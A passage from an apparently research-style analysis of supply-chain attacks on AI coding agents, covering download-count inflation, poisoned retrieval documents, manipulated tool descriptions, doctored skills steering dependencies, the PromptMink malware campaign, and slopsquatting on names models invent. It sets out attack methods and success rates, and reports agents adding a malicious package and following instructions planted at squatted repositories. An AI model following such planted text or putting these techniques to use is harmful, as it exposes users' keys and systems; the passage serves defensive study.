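Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a separate flaw in how ClawHub recorded downloads, which also let an attacker manipulate the rankings. According to Silverfort, the download count is the first thing a user notices in ClawHub's search results. The count can influence even users who ignore it, because it helps determine which skills they see first. The PyPI experiments didn't test this second way to raise p, the share of install decisions an attacker wins.

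Download counts can also be inflated on established registries, not just on a young marketplace with careless code. PyPI was two decades old when it counted 100 downloads of the same package from one script run by researchers. Limiting repeat downloads would make faking harder, but registries can't ignore all repeats, because a large company's machines may have good reasons to fetch the same package thousands of times.

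### Inflation that nobody intends

Paramitha's review found that ordinary use of AI tools also inflates popularity signals. The web sources and Reddit threads contained no documented cases of anyone choosing packages differently as a result. The review also found people promoting projects in ways that outsiders can't distinguish from honest activity. The proposed remedies often replaced one easily produced signal with another or combined several, but attackers can now fake those as well.

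Agents inflate download counts partly because they may start each task in a fresh sandbox, where every package they need counts as a new download. A developer's computer can reuse stored copies instead. The automated builds that test an agent's changes can add more downloads. If an agent chooses a package once and the project then goes through five fresh builds, the registry may count six downloads for a single install decision.

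Automated downloads were common before agents. Sonatype's *Trust At Machine Scale* counted 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from the PyPI, npm, NuGet and Maven Central registries. That's more than 1,000 for every person on Earth, and Sonatype describes much of the traffic as repeat downloads.

Downloads of old versions also suggest how much downloading is automated. pepy.tech's *pip* counts downloads of Python's standard installer and includes automated builds unless the reader excludes them. In one quarter of 2026, it recorded 45.4 million downloads of version 9.0.3, which came out in 2018. Few people would choose that version today, so most of these downloads probably came from old build instructions that nobody has updated.

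The evidence that agents contribute to download growth is indirect. Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne examined 40 popular Python libraries for data science. Downloads grew by about 2.4% a month (33% a year) in the 16 months before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and by about 5.4% a month (88% a year) in the 16 months after it. But many other things changed during the same period, and a different starting date would give different growth rates.

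Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne also checked whether the libraries' weekly downloads rose and fell with those of five software kits from AI companies. After they removed the long-term trends, the average correlation was 0.18 in the period that began with ChatGPT's release and 0.37 in the period after Claude Code's. Developers use these kits to connect their own programs to AI models, so the kits' downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are writing code. Automated builds may also install the kits and the libraries together, which would raise both download counts in weeks with many builds.

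Registries could measure this more directly if agents identified themselves. PyPI's public log records the installer, such as pip, but an agent that runs pip can look just like a person who does. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, has software that labels each request from an agent with the name of the harness. The site has received tens of millions of these requests, but more than a third of them were still labeled "unknown" in June 2026. The published data compare harnesses with one another and don't show what share of all traffic comes from agents.

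Download counts can also be too low. Amplifying treats npm's figure for Claude Code as a minimum because people can also install the tool without npm. It excludes the brief jump in Codex installs from its estimate of demand because the pattern suggests automated traffic around a new release.

Even an accurate count of agents' choices can mislead. Suppose 1,000 developers choose between two equally good packages and split evenly. Copies of one model then make 9,000 more installs, all of the same package. The counts are now 9,500 and 500, so one package looks 19 times as popular, although the developers had no preference. If later choosers rely on the counts, the gap will keep growing. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is weak among people, at least for little-known packages. Among agents, its strength depends on whether they look at the counts.

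Noisy download counts also help attackers hide fake downloads. A sudden jump of several thousand downloads used to be a reason to look more closely at a small package. If agents and builds regularly cause such jumps, a registry will waste much of its effort if it investigates them all and miss the fakes if it ignores them. Labels like Hugging Face's would help separate agents from people in honest traffic, but they wouldn't stop faking, because an attacker's script can leave out the label or send a false one.

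## How agents pick packages and how the choice is steered

An agent gets package names from what its model learned in training, from pages it finds by searching, and from text that comes with the task, such as the project's files or a skill. It can also make names up. For an attacker, the sources differ mainly in how much effort it takes to influence them. Anyone can publish a web page or a skill, but only the developer can change what a released model has learned.

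### Packages that models remember

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 short Python tasks. The prompt told the models to use an external library, but the task descriptions didn't name the ones in the reference solutions, so each model had to pick from memory. Each model answered every task three times and used only 32 to 39 different libraries in total. For all eight models, the three most used were NumPy for calculations, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

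More than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025, so the models' selection seems narrow. The tasks may explain much of this, because their reference solutions used only 34 libraries. The models also used NumPy for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it, which is better evidence of habit. NumPy wasn't necessarily a bad choice for those tasks, since a task can have several good solutions.

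In a second experiment with fewer constraints, the models wrote the first code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. All eight models used Requests and BeautifulSoup in every web scraper, and SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of database projects. For web servers, 88% of the answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer library that has recently gained users much faster.

The models didn't always favour the same package. For distributed computing, which spreads a job over several machines, Llama and Mistral always used Dask, while Qwen always used Ray. An attacker who tests an attack on one model may therefore learn little about another, at least for tasks with no standard package.

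Asking a model which library it would choose does not reliably show which one it will use in a task. Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project and compared the rankings with the libraries they had used. The agreement was statistically significant in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project. Part of the reason may be statistical, because when a model uses Flask every time, there is little usage to rank. But the mismatch also appeared with programming languages, where the models' top recommendation was the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

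In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) ran a simpler test, asking models to complete a line of code that imports a machine learning package. DeepSeek-v3 wrote `sklearn` in all 100 trials and GPT-4o in 89. The test set the models' randomness to zero, which makes repetition likely, but raising it didn't add much variety. `sklearn` is the correct name inside a program, but an agent that copied it into an install command would get the deprecated PyPI stub described earlier.

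Twist and colleagues studied only models from 2024 or earlier. They cite early evidence from *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) that agents working in existing projects use a more diverse set of libraries and are disciplined about adding new ones.

If models do stick to famous packages, an attacker will find it hard to get them to choose an unknown one. But these experiments are too small to show that models never choose the attacker's package. In the earlier example, an attack paid for itself if agents chose the package in one decision out of 500, and 100 runs have about an 82% chance of missing a package that a model chooses that rarely. Models working from memory also name packages that don't exist, which the next section covers.

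### When an agent looks things up

Many coding tools search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This helps models use libraries they don't know well, but also lets whoever wrote the documents influence which packages the models pick.

Ye and colleagues tested how far this influence goes with an attacker who can add documents to the collection but can't change existing ones, see the user's request or look inside the model. Each false document is a copy of a real one with two changes. One makes the search rank it higher, and the other presents the attacker's package as a good choice.

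The attack worked more than half the time for popular libraries such as Matplotlib and seaborn. Matplotlib was one of the three libraries models favoured most in Twist and colleagues' study, so text in the prompt can outweigh even a strong preference. The attack could also succeed when only one document in 10,000 was false, though perhaps not more than half the time.

These rates measure what the models wrote. For the attack to work, someone still has to install the package, and Ye and colleagues assume a developer who runs suggested code without checking it. They also point out that the attacker doesn't need to upload the package first. An attacker could plant the documents, see which ones work, and only then publish packages under the names that models have started to recommend.

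Researchers have studied in more detail how agents choose between tools, such as weather services or email checkers. An agent usually sees only each tool's name, description and required inputs, similar to what a package registry shows in its search results.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses ten tasks with five suitable tools each, following *BiasBusters*, a study by Blankenstein and colleagues of biases in how models select tools. Each tool gets about 20% of the requests on average, although models often strongly prefer one even before the attack. A model then rewrites one tool's name and description, receives a count of how many of 100 requests now go to that tool, and tries again for up to ten rounds. In the main experiment, the same model served as both attacker and agent.

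Sneh and colleagues also tried adding a fixed boast to the end of the tool's description, saying that the tool was the best available, well maintained, widely used and trusted by a famous company. As a defence, they had the agent's model reword every description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the agent chose the promoted tool, averaged over all tasks and tools.

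| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak after rewording | ToolTweak rehearsed against rewording | Boast | Boast after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 45 | 89 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 38 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 47 | 61 | 33 |
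| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

The crude boast beat ToolTweak on every model except DeepSeek, so an attacker may not need a sophisticated method. Rehearsal helped mainly against the defence, which rewords descriptions but leaves names unchanged. Rewording removed most of the boast's advantage but much less of ToolTweak's, and an attacker who rehearsed against the defence regained part of the lost advantage. One reason may be the unchanged names, which Sneh and colleagues found strongly influence the choice.

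ToolTweak's figures are the best of up to ten rounds, so luck may account for a few points of the smaller gains. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. An attacker who couldn't see any user requests or competing tools still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who could.

Wording that worked on one model often worked on others. DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the description. Gemini and Llama mostly chose it 20% to 40% of the time. This is better for the attacker than the distributed computing example suggests. Testing on a different model from the one an agent uses may not predict which package the agent picks by default, but persuasive wording seems to carry over to some extent.

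Sneh and colleagues' other defence was to filter descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, since manipulated text might look odd. The attackers' descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals, and the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. The attackers' descriptions were also much longer, and combining length with perplexity separated the groups better, but Sneh and colleagues didn't test a filter based on both.

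The boast was a simplified version of one from *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used one tool more than seven times as often as the other when its description included a sentence saying that it was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. The order of the tools also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

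An attacker can also push competing tools off an agent's shortlist. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) simulates a marketplace with 300 tools, in which a search step shortlists ten and a model picks one. Over ten rounds, a publisher adds five useless tools, sees what the agent picks, and replaces them with new ones. Near-copies of suitable tools pushed the right tool off the shortlist at least once in 89% of trials. In a separate test, where the added tools had labels suggesting that they were official or a newer version, the agent had at most about a 20% chance of choosing well in all ten rounds.

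That last figure looks worse than it is, because a single bad choice in ten rounds counts as a failure. An agent that chose well 85% of the time would also get through all ten only about 20% of the time. The models were small as well, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

None of these experiments involved packages, and none of the tools was as common in models' training data as NumPy is. Descriptions probably matter more in specialised areas where the model has no default choice than when a well-known package meets the need.

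### Instructions that come with the task

Agents treat skills as trusted guidance, and a skill can influence every task for which the agent loads it. The dependency steering attack in *Trust Me, Import This* exploits this by making small changes to a useful skill that steer the agent towards the attacker's package. The paper's definition of "skill" includes the instruction files that developers keep in their projects and share as templates.

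Simply recommending the package in the skill often works moderately well, but a reviewer can easily spot it, so the study automates the search for subtler edits. A program proposes an edit, a model writes code with the edited skill, and a second model scores the result on whether the code uses the package, whether the edit looks legitimate and how naturally it reads. The program can also give the lowest score to any edit that contains the package's name, in which case an auditor who searches the skill for suspicious package names would find nothing.

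The study measures success as the share of ordinary programming requests for which the agent's code or install commands include the attacker's package. It reports high success rates on several open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, and reports that the edits also worked on other models and other kinds of task. Skill scanners and AI auditors had difficulty detecting the edits. As with ImportSnare, the experiments did not go as far as installing the package.

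The attack only reaches people who load the skill, so p, the share of all install decisions that the attacker wins, is lower than the attack's success rate. If 1% of the users who need a package have loaded the malicious skill, and it works half the time, p is 0.5%. That's 2.5 times the break-even share of 0.2% in the earlier example. A skill can also promote packages for many different needs, which would spread the cost of getting people to load it.

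Agents with several skills installed have to choose which one to use, and attackers can also influence that choice. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put matching details in a skill's description and in a reusable prompt, so that the skill looked like the best fit for anyone who used the prompt. Neither contained an instruction to prefer the skill. Across eight models, the skill's share of requests rose from 15.2% to 63.5%.

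Human reviewers blocked only 2.9% of these texts, compared with 91.4% when the texts openly told the agent which skill to use. Reviewing skills for suspicious wording therefore seems a weak defence, because each text is harmless by itself. But the attack works only if the user has installed the attacker's skill and also copies the attacker's prompt, perhaps from a website where people share or sell prompts, and few users are likely to do both.

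### Whether agents respond to stars and downloads

Agents could favour popular packages without checking how popular they are, because popular packages probably appear more often in the code that models train on. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the libraries that models used to answer questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Those libraries had a median of 6,962 stars, although at least one had none.

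Such preferences can lag well behind current popularity. Ray and Celery had more stars than Dask and were gaining them faster when Twist and colleagues compared them. But 52% of the answers for distributed computing used Dask, 16% used Ray and 0.4% used Celery. Polars, a newer alternative to pandas, was gaining stars twice as fast as pandas, but no model used it in the benchmark tasks. Buying stars for a new package would not change what a model picks from memory.

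A package's star or download count might affect whether an agent that sees it chooses the package. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving a coding agent the same task with different counts, so the evidence has to come from related choices.

In the closest test, Faghih and colleagues added claims about GitHub stars to tool descriptions. In 59% of cases, GPT-4.1 correctly used a tool that claimed over 1,000 stars, compared with 50% for an otherwise identical tool (it sometimes used both). Claiming 100,000 stars did no better, at 58% to 50%. The star claims had no effect on the small Qwen model. Claims about the number of users had a slightly larger effect on GPT-4.1.

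By contrast, when a tool's description included the claim that it was actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used that tool in 80% of cases and the other in 19%. An attacker can add this claim for free, and it worked far better than a claim of 100,000 stars, which would cost at least $10,000 to back up at ten cents per star. However, a star count shown by GitHub may be more convincing than one claimed by the tool's own publisher.

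Shopping experiments come closer to showing agents real counts. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had three models choose from eight products on a mock shopping site. The researchers randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, labels and position on the page, so differences in the models' choices show the effect of each.

They fitted a model in which every product has a weight, and the chance of buying it is its weight divided by the total for all eight. Doubling the number of reviews multiplies a product's weight by 2^β. If the product had a 10% chance at first, its new chance is

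0.1·2^β / (0.9 + 0.1·2^β)

The estimates of β are 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Doubling a product's reviews therefore raises a 10% chance of being chosen to about 13%, 16% and 14% for the three models, in that order. Adding 0.1 to its average rating raises the same 10% chance to 15%, 20% and 16%, and a label saying that the site recommends the product raises it to 24%, 20% and 43%.

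GitHub stars are more like a review count than a rating, since nobody can give a project a low score. By analogy, agents would respond to stars, but less than to an endorsement. The formula may not hold for an attacker who buys thousands of stars, because Allouah and colleagues deliberately tested only modest changes in review counts.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how AI agents and people choose between similar products. Seventeen models chose from pairs of products, some labelled, for example, as best sellers or as bought by more than 50,000 customers. For 14 of the models, a product was 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it had the higher rating. Among 30 people who saw the same products, the increase was 5 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

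The labels mattered most when the products had equal ratings and prices. For GPT-5, they added 53 points on average in that case, compared with 13 points when ratings and prices differed. These averages cover ten labels, including special offers and expert recommendations. A recommendation from a well-known review site had the largest effect, and the best-seller label had the third largest.

Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect of bought stars on people's downloads. The shopping results suggest that agents could respond more strongly than people, but coding agents choose under very different conditions. The shopping agents saw every product's details and had to buy one, while a coding agent can write an install command from memory without seeing star counts. Coding agents can also base their choice on a package's documentation and their own tests.

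Popularity can affect an agent's choice through search rankings, even if the agent never sees a download count. Allouah and colleagues found that all three models they tested favoured products near the top of the page. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. The models still favoured the top of the list when they received plain text instead of a page, which is how a coding agent would usually see search results. An attacker could therefore gain from inflating download counts wherever those counts affect the ranking, as they do on ClawHub.

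Telling agents to ignore such signals helps in some cases. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the labels lost nearly all their effect. But in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, telling models to ignore a product's position made little difference. A harness developer might do better to shuffle search results than to tell the model to ignore their order.

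The effects may also change with each model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. Such an update could make attackers' and defenders' earlier tests useless.

### PromptMink

Attackers have already published packages that AI agents then used. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. The campaign targeted cryptocurrency developers with 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, mostly on npm.

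The attackers used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Most of their many dependencies were well known and harmless, but a few were second-layer packages that stole passwords and keys. Anyone who installed a first-layer package also got the malicious ones, because package managers install dependencies automatically.

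This let the attackers replace the malicious layer without losing the reputation of the packages that attracted users. npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025. The attackers republished its code under another name the same day, then updated a first-layer package to depend on it. In the profit formula, the removal ended T for the malicious package but not for the one that people and agents chose.

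Pezo found two cases of agents using that first-layer package. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, wrote that the package had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. The other was openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trading program apparently written for a programming competition. On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the package as a dependency. According to Pezo, the program then ran the malicious code, which exposed the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets.

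The co-author line shows that Claude contributed to the commit, but not who chose the package. The developer may have asked for it by name, or Claude may have found it by searching. Claude is less likely to have recalled it from training, since the package was only about five months old. A log of the session would show what Claude had read before the package appeared in the project.

Pezo argues that the attackers were probably targeting coding agents, citing the large number of packages and the boasts in their documentation about how well each one does its job. This fits the experiments in which boastful tool descriptions were very effective, and the idea that descriptions matter most in specialised areas.

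There may be a simpler explanation, however: the documentation is enthusiastic because a model wrote it that way by default, and any appeal to agents was unplanned. The attackers used AI to write much of their material, and one file still contained a model-generated question about whether to disguise the documentation too.

Pezo also writes that the packages were better at fooling agents than people. Two cases of agents using a package can't establish this without a count of the people who installed it, and people's installs are harder to recognise because they have no co-author line. The attribution to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, is better supported, with evidence including similar servers, targets and methods in earlier campaigns, but it doesn't establish whether the attackers meant to fool agents or people.

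Finally, Pezo points out that attackers can rehearse. The ToolTweak experiments show this is feasible and that two rounds can be enough. It is unknown whether the PromptMink attackers rehearsed, and their packages are unlikely to contain evidence of it, because a rehearsal takes place on the attacker's own computer.

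## Lookalike names and names that models invent

If someone will install an unknown package by mistake, an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is good. Typosquatting relies on human slips, which are scattered over many names. An attacker needs fewer names for slopsquatting, which relies on names that models invent, because models repeat their mistakes.

### Scattered slips and repeated inventions

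An eight-letter package name has more than 400 misspellings that change, add or drop one letter, not counting those with digits or hyphens. An attacker who registers one of them catches only the people who make that particular mistake, though some mistakes are more likely than others. Registries also block some of these names. According to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones. It had no such protection in 2017, when an attacker published `crossenv`, an imitation of the popular package `cross-env`.

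Models' mistakes are more regular. In *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security in 2025 and the baseline for most later work, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

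The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

To see whether the names were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names quickly. A name that reappears in a single rerun has at least a 70% chance of being one that came back every time, because only 18% of the names came back in some runs but not all.

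These reruns used identical prompts, but victims will word their requests differently. Also, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, so an attacker in 2024 usually had to know which model the victims used.

### Names that five models share

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Version 4, from November 2026, covers 199,840 answers and replaces the figures in earlier versions.

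| Model | Invented mentions | Share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models in how often they invent package names has closed, at least among leading models. The commercial models have hardly improved on the best one from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of the packages it named. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented names among its package mentions but the lowest share of answers containing one, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

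The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, without asking the models follow-up questions. Deciding which names count as invented is also difficult. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with old package lists and counted some correct import statements as errors, because some names, like `sklearn`, are correct in import statements but not in install commands. Fixing these mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that other studies had counted modules that come with the programming language as invented packages, which inflated rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

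Version 4 counts a name as invented only if two separate checks of the live registry, run in two rounds on consecutive days, both failed to find it, or if someone registered it after the model wrote it. By this test, the five models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented.

The 104 names that all five models invented are 4.6% of the invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or about 42%. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other names. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since a name must appear at least five times to come from all five models, but that minimum accounts for only 520 of the 2,699 mentions.

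Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models make the same mistake. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on similar text. Models also apply naming patterns too broadly. For example, they try to install `@ember/service`, which looks like a package but is a module inside a larger one. No outsider can register that name, because the Ember project owns all package names that begin with `@ember/`.

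Of the 104 shared names, 54 are also lookalikes, a single edit away from a real package's name, and these account for 58% of the shared names' mentions. Some of the resemblance is chance, because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names and a short invented name will often be similar to one of them. Even so, the earlier point that checks for near-misspellings do little against slopsquatting seems less true of the names that models invent most.

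Churilov estimates that all the model calls cost about $1,160, or $11 for each shared name. An attacker could start by spending much less, since DeepSeek's 39,969 answers cost $11.11 in total. A third of the names that DeepSeek or GPT-5.4-mini invented came from both models.

### How many invented names get registered

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. In April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day the list also went into a public code repository by mistake, where it stayed until 7 November.

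By then, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (about 1%), including one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others. The main comparison was between 87 published names and 101 similar unpublished names that exactly four models had invented. Nobody had registered any of the published names, but someone had registered two of the others. The 95% confidence interval rules out publication raising the registration rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so perhaps no attacker ever saw it.

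At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the remaining 22, and researchers and defenders also reserve names, so there could be anywhere from one to 23 attacks.

The 1% figure leaves out names attackers had taken before April. Of the 2,464 names Churilov checked against the live registries, 161 already belonged to packages when the models generated them, and some of these could be earlier slopsquats. At least 23 of the names the models generated had once been used for malware. This doesn't prove the attackers were slopsquatting, since the models may have learned those names from the malicious packages, or articles about them, in their training data.

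### What a registered name brings in

In theory, holding the 104 shared names looks profitable. Together, they came up about once in every 74 answers. If every mention led to an install worth 50 cents, as in the earlier example, an attacker who held all of them would recover the $1,160 after about 172,000 answers.

The clearest real case suggests much lower income. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, claimed the unregistered npm name `react-codeshift`, which combines the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, reports that the name first appeared in a commit of 47 skills that a model had written. Other people copied the project, and by the time Eriksen found the name, it was in 237 repositories, including a Japanese translation.

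The skills contained instructions to run the package, so the mistake no longer depended on a model inventing the name again. A newer model that would never make up `react-codeshift` might still follow the skill. Models are much more likely to write a false name when the text they are given already contains one. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, the share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points, and for Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) also found rates of 0% to 10% on routine coding tasks but 40% to 73% on prompts designed as bait.

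But after Eriksen claimed the name `react-codeshift`, the package received only a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these downloads to agents following the skills, though security scanners and other automated systems also download packages. At 50 cents per download, an attacker would earn about a dollar a day.

Other names have been downloaded more often. `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package that Durnas suspects of being a slopsquat, still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. In 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept suggesting, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. On the same assumption, those downloads would be worth about $165 a day. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its projects, which may partly explain why `huggingface-cli`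 had so many more downloads.

### Why attackers register so few names

These cases suggest that the registration rate is low partly because a rehearsal can show an attacker p for an invented name but not λ, the number of install decisions a day. Even a name that appears in every answer to a question is of little use to an attacker if hardly anyone asks that question.

Registries' logs of failed requests show which missing packages people are trying to install, and so which invented names would be most useful to attackers. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word "slopsquatting" to a conversation about these logs. Attackers don't normally have the logs, but registries could use them to decide which names to block first.

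Another reason is that registries already block many of the best names for attackers. When Churilov shared the earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team said an outsider could register 41 of its PyPI names, and Socket said the same of 12 of its 18 npm names. Together, these make up roughly four in ten of the names on the list.

Many invented names also never lead to an install. Churilov's counts include import statements in code that nobody ran, and a developer or agent who gets an error message may look up the right package before installing anything. The next section covers how often agents notice a wrong name.

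Finally, attackers have better options. The Databricks data described earlier suggest that poisoned releases reach far more machines, so an attacker with limited time may prefer one stolen maintainer account to a hundred names with unknown traffic. None of the studies shows how much each reason contributes. Six months is also a short time to judge by, and half of the registrations of unpublished names came more than 89 days into the period.

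### HalluSquatting

Attackers have information about demand for repositories and skills that they lack for packages. GitHub and ClawHub show which projects are popular, so an attacker can pick a project that many people are about to request and work out which wrong address a model will give for it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting.

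A GitHub address contains the owner's name as well as the project's. When people ask an agent to "clone" (download a copy of) a project and give only the project's name, the model has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the download command for ten projects from 2025 and five from 2013 to 2018, 100 times each. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of cases for the recent projects but only 0.9% for the old ones, probably because only the old ones were in their training data. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model gave an owner's name that nobody had registered, so an attacker could have registered it.

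The researchers chose recent projects that were trending on GitHub. This makes the test hard for the models, but it is realistic because an attacker would also look for projects that are popular and too new to be in the models' training data.

In tests with three models in Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched the web before downloading, and 0.9% when it hadn't. But the agent skipped the search in about a third of runs, and whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. For most of the projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when told to "clone" them, but for some it usually did when asked to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite.

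Spira and colleagues then registered the wrong address most likely to be used for one trending project. They put instructions and scripts imitating an attack at that address, and made them visible only during the experiments. They tested six coding assistants 20 times each, and the whole attack worked in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant. Some assistants followed the instructions as soon as they downloaded the project, and others only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run it.

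Agents confused skills even more easily. When asked to install ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, OpenClaw never chose the right one in 40 trials with four models, and in 38 of them it chose the same unregistered name. This happened partly because the agent dropped a word from the skill's name, and partly because ClawHub lists each skill under both a title and a separate identifier. A user who copied the title could send the agent looking for a name that didn't exist.

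The skills that Spira and colleagues published were harmless copies of the real ones, so the study didn't test whether ClawHub's scanners would have caught malware. ClawHub made this point in its reply, but said it was considering reserving high-risk names. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and several AI companies said invented names were outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws.

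In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks for a recommendation with no particular skill in mind. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 combinations of models and agents. Depending on the combination, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct skill names recommended didn't exist. These figures count each name once, so they aren't comparable with Churilov's rates. Half of the invented names were at least six edits away from any real skill's name, too far for a typical typosquatting filter to flag.

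Here, searching the web didn't solve the problem, even though nearly all the systems had instructions to do it. The two results are compatible because a search for a real project usually finds its address, while a search for an invented skill name such as "text editor tool" finds plenty of pages about text editors but no evidence of whether a skill with that name exists.

### Fixes for the model

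Researchers have tried to stop models from inventing names as they write without changing the models, for example by retrieving names from a list of real packages or skills. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on four open models, retrieval reduced the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-protected system named the right skill only about once in six attempts, mostly because it often recommended nothing. Djire and colleagues tested retrieval for packages on eight small models in four programming languages, and it reduced the rate of invented names in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

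Djire and colleagues also tried changing how the model picks each word. The simplest method, always picking the most likely word, gave the best average balance between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages. It can't remove invented names that are the model's most likely answer, as the persistent names in the 2024 study appear to be. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented names altogether by monitoring the output as the model writes it.

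A model can also check its own answers. In the 2024 study, three of four models could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75% of the time. But in Yuan and colleagues' tests with skills, models did no better than chance. Most of these models had finished training before skills became common, which may explain the difference.

The earlier discussion of monoculture raised the idea of requiring two models to agree on a name. This would have removed 92.8% of the invented skill names, but also more than half of the real ones. It might work less well for packages, because 42% of the invented mentions were of names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Even so, an invented name would get through only if two models made the same mistake on the same request.

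Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, instead retrained the model to unlearn invented names. Their program has the model answer coding questions, looks up each package it names in a saved copy of PyPI's list, and adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty:

L = L_valid + 1.25·L_invented + L_other

The first term makes real package names more likely. The last keeps the rest of the text close to what the model already writes, because without it the model's coding ability deteriorated badly. The middle term makes invented names less likely. It is equivalent to

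L_invented = log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

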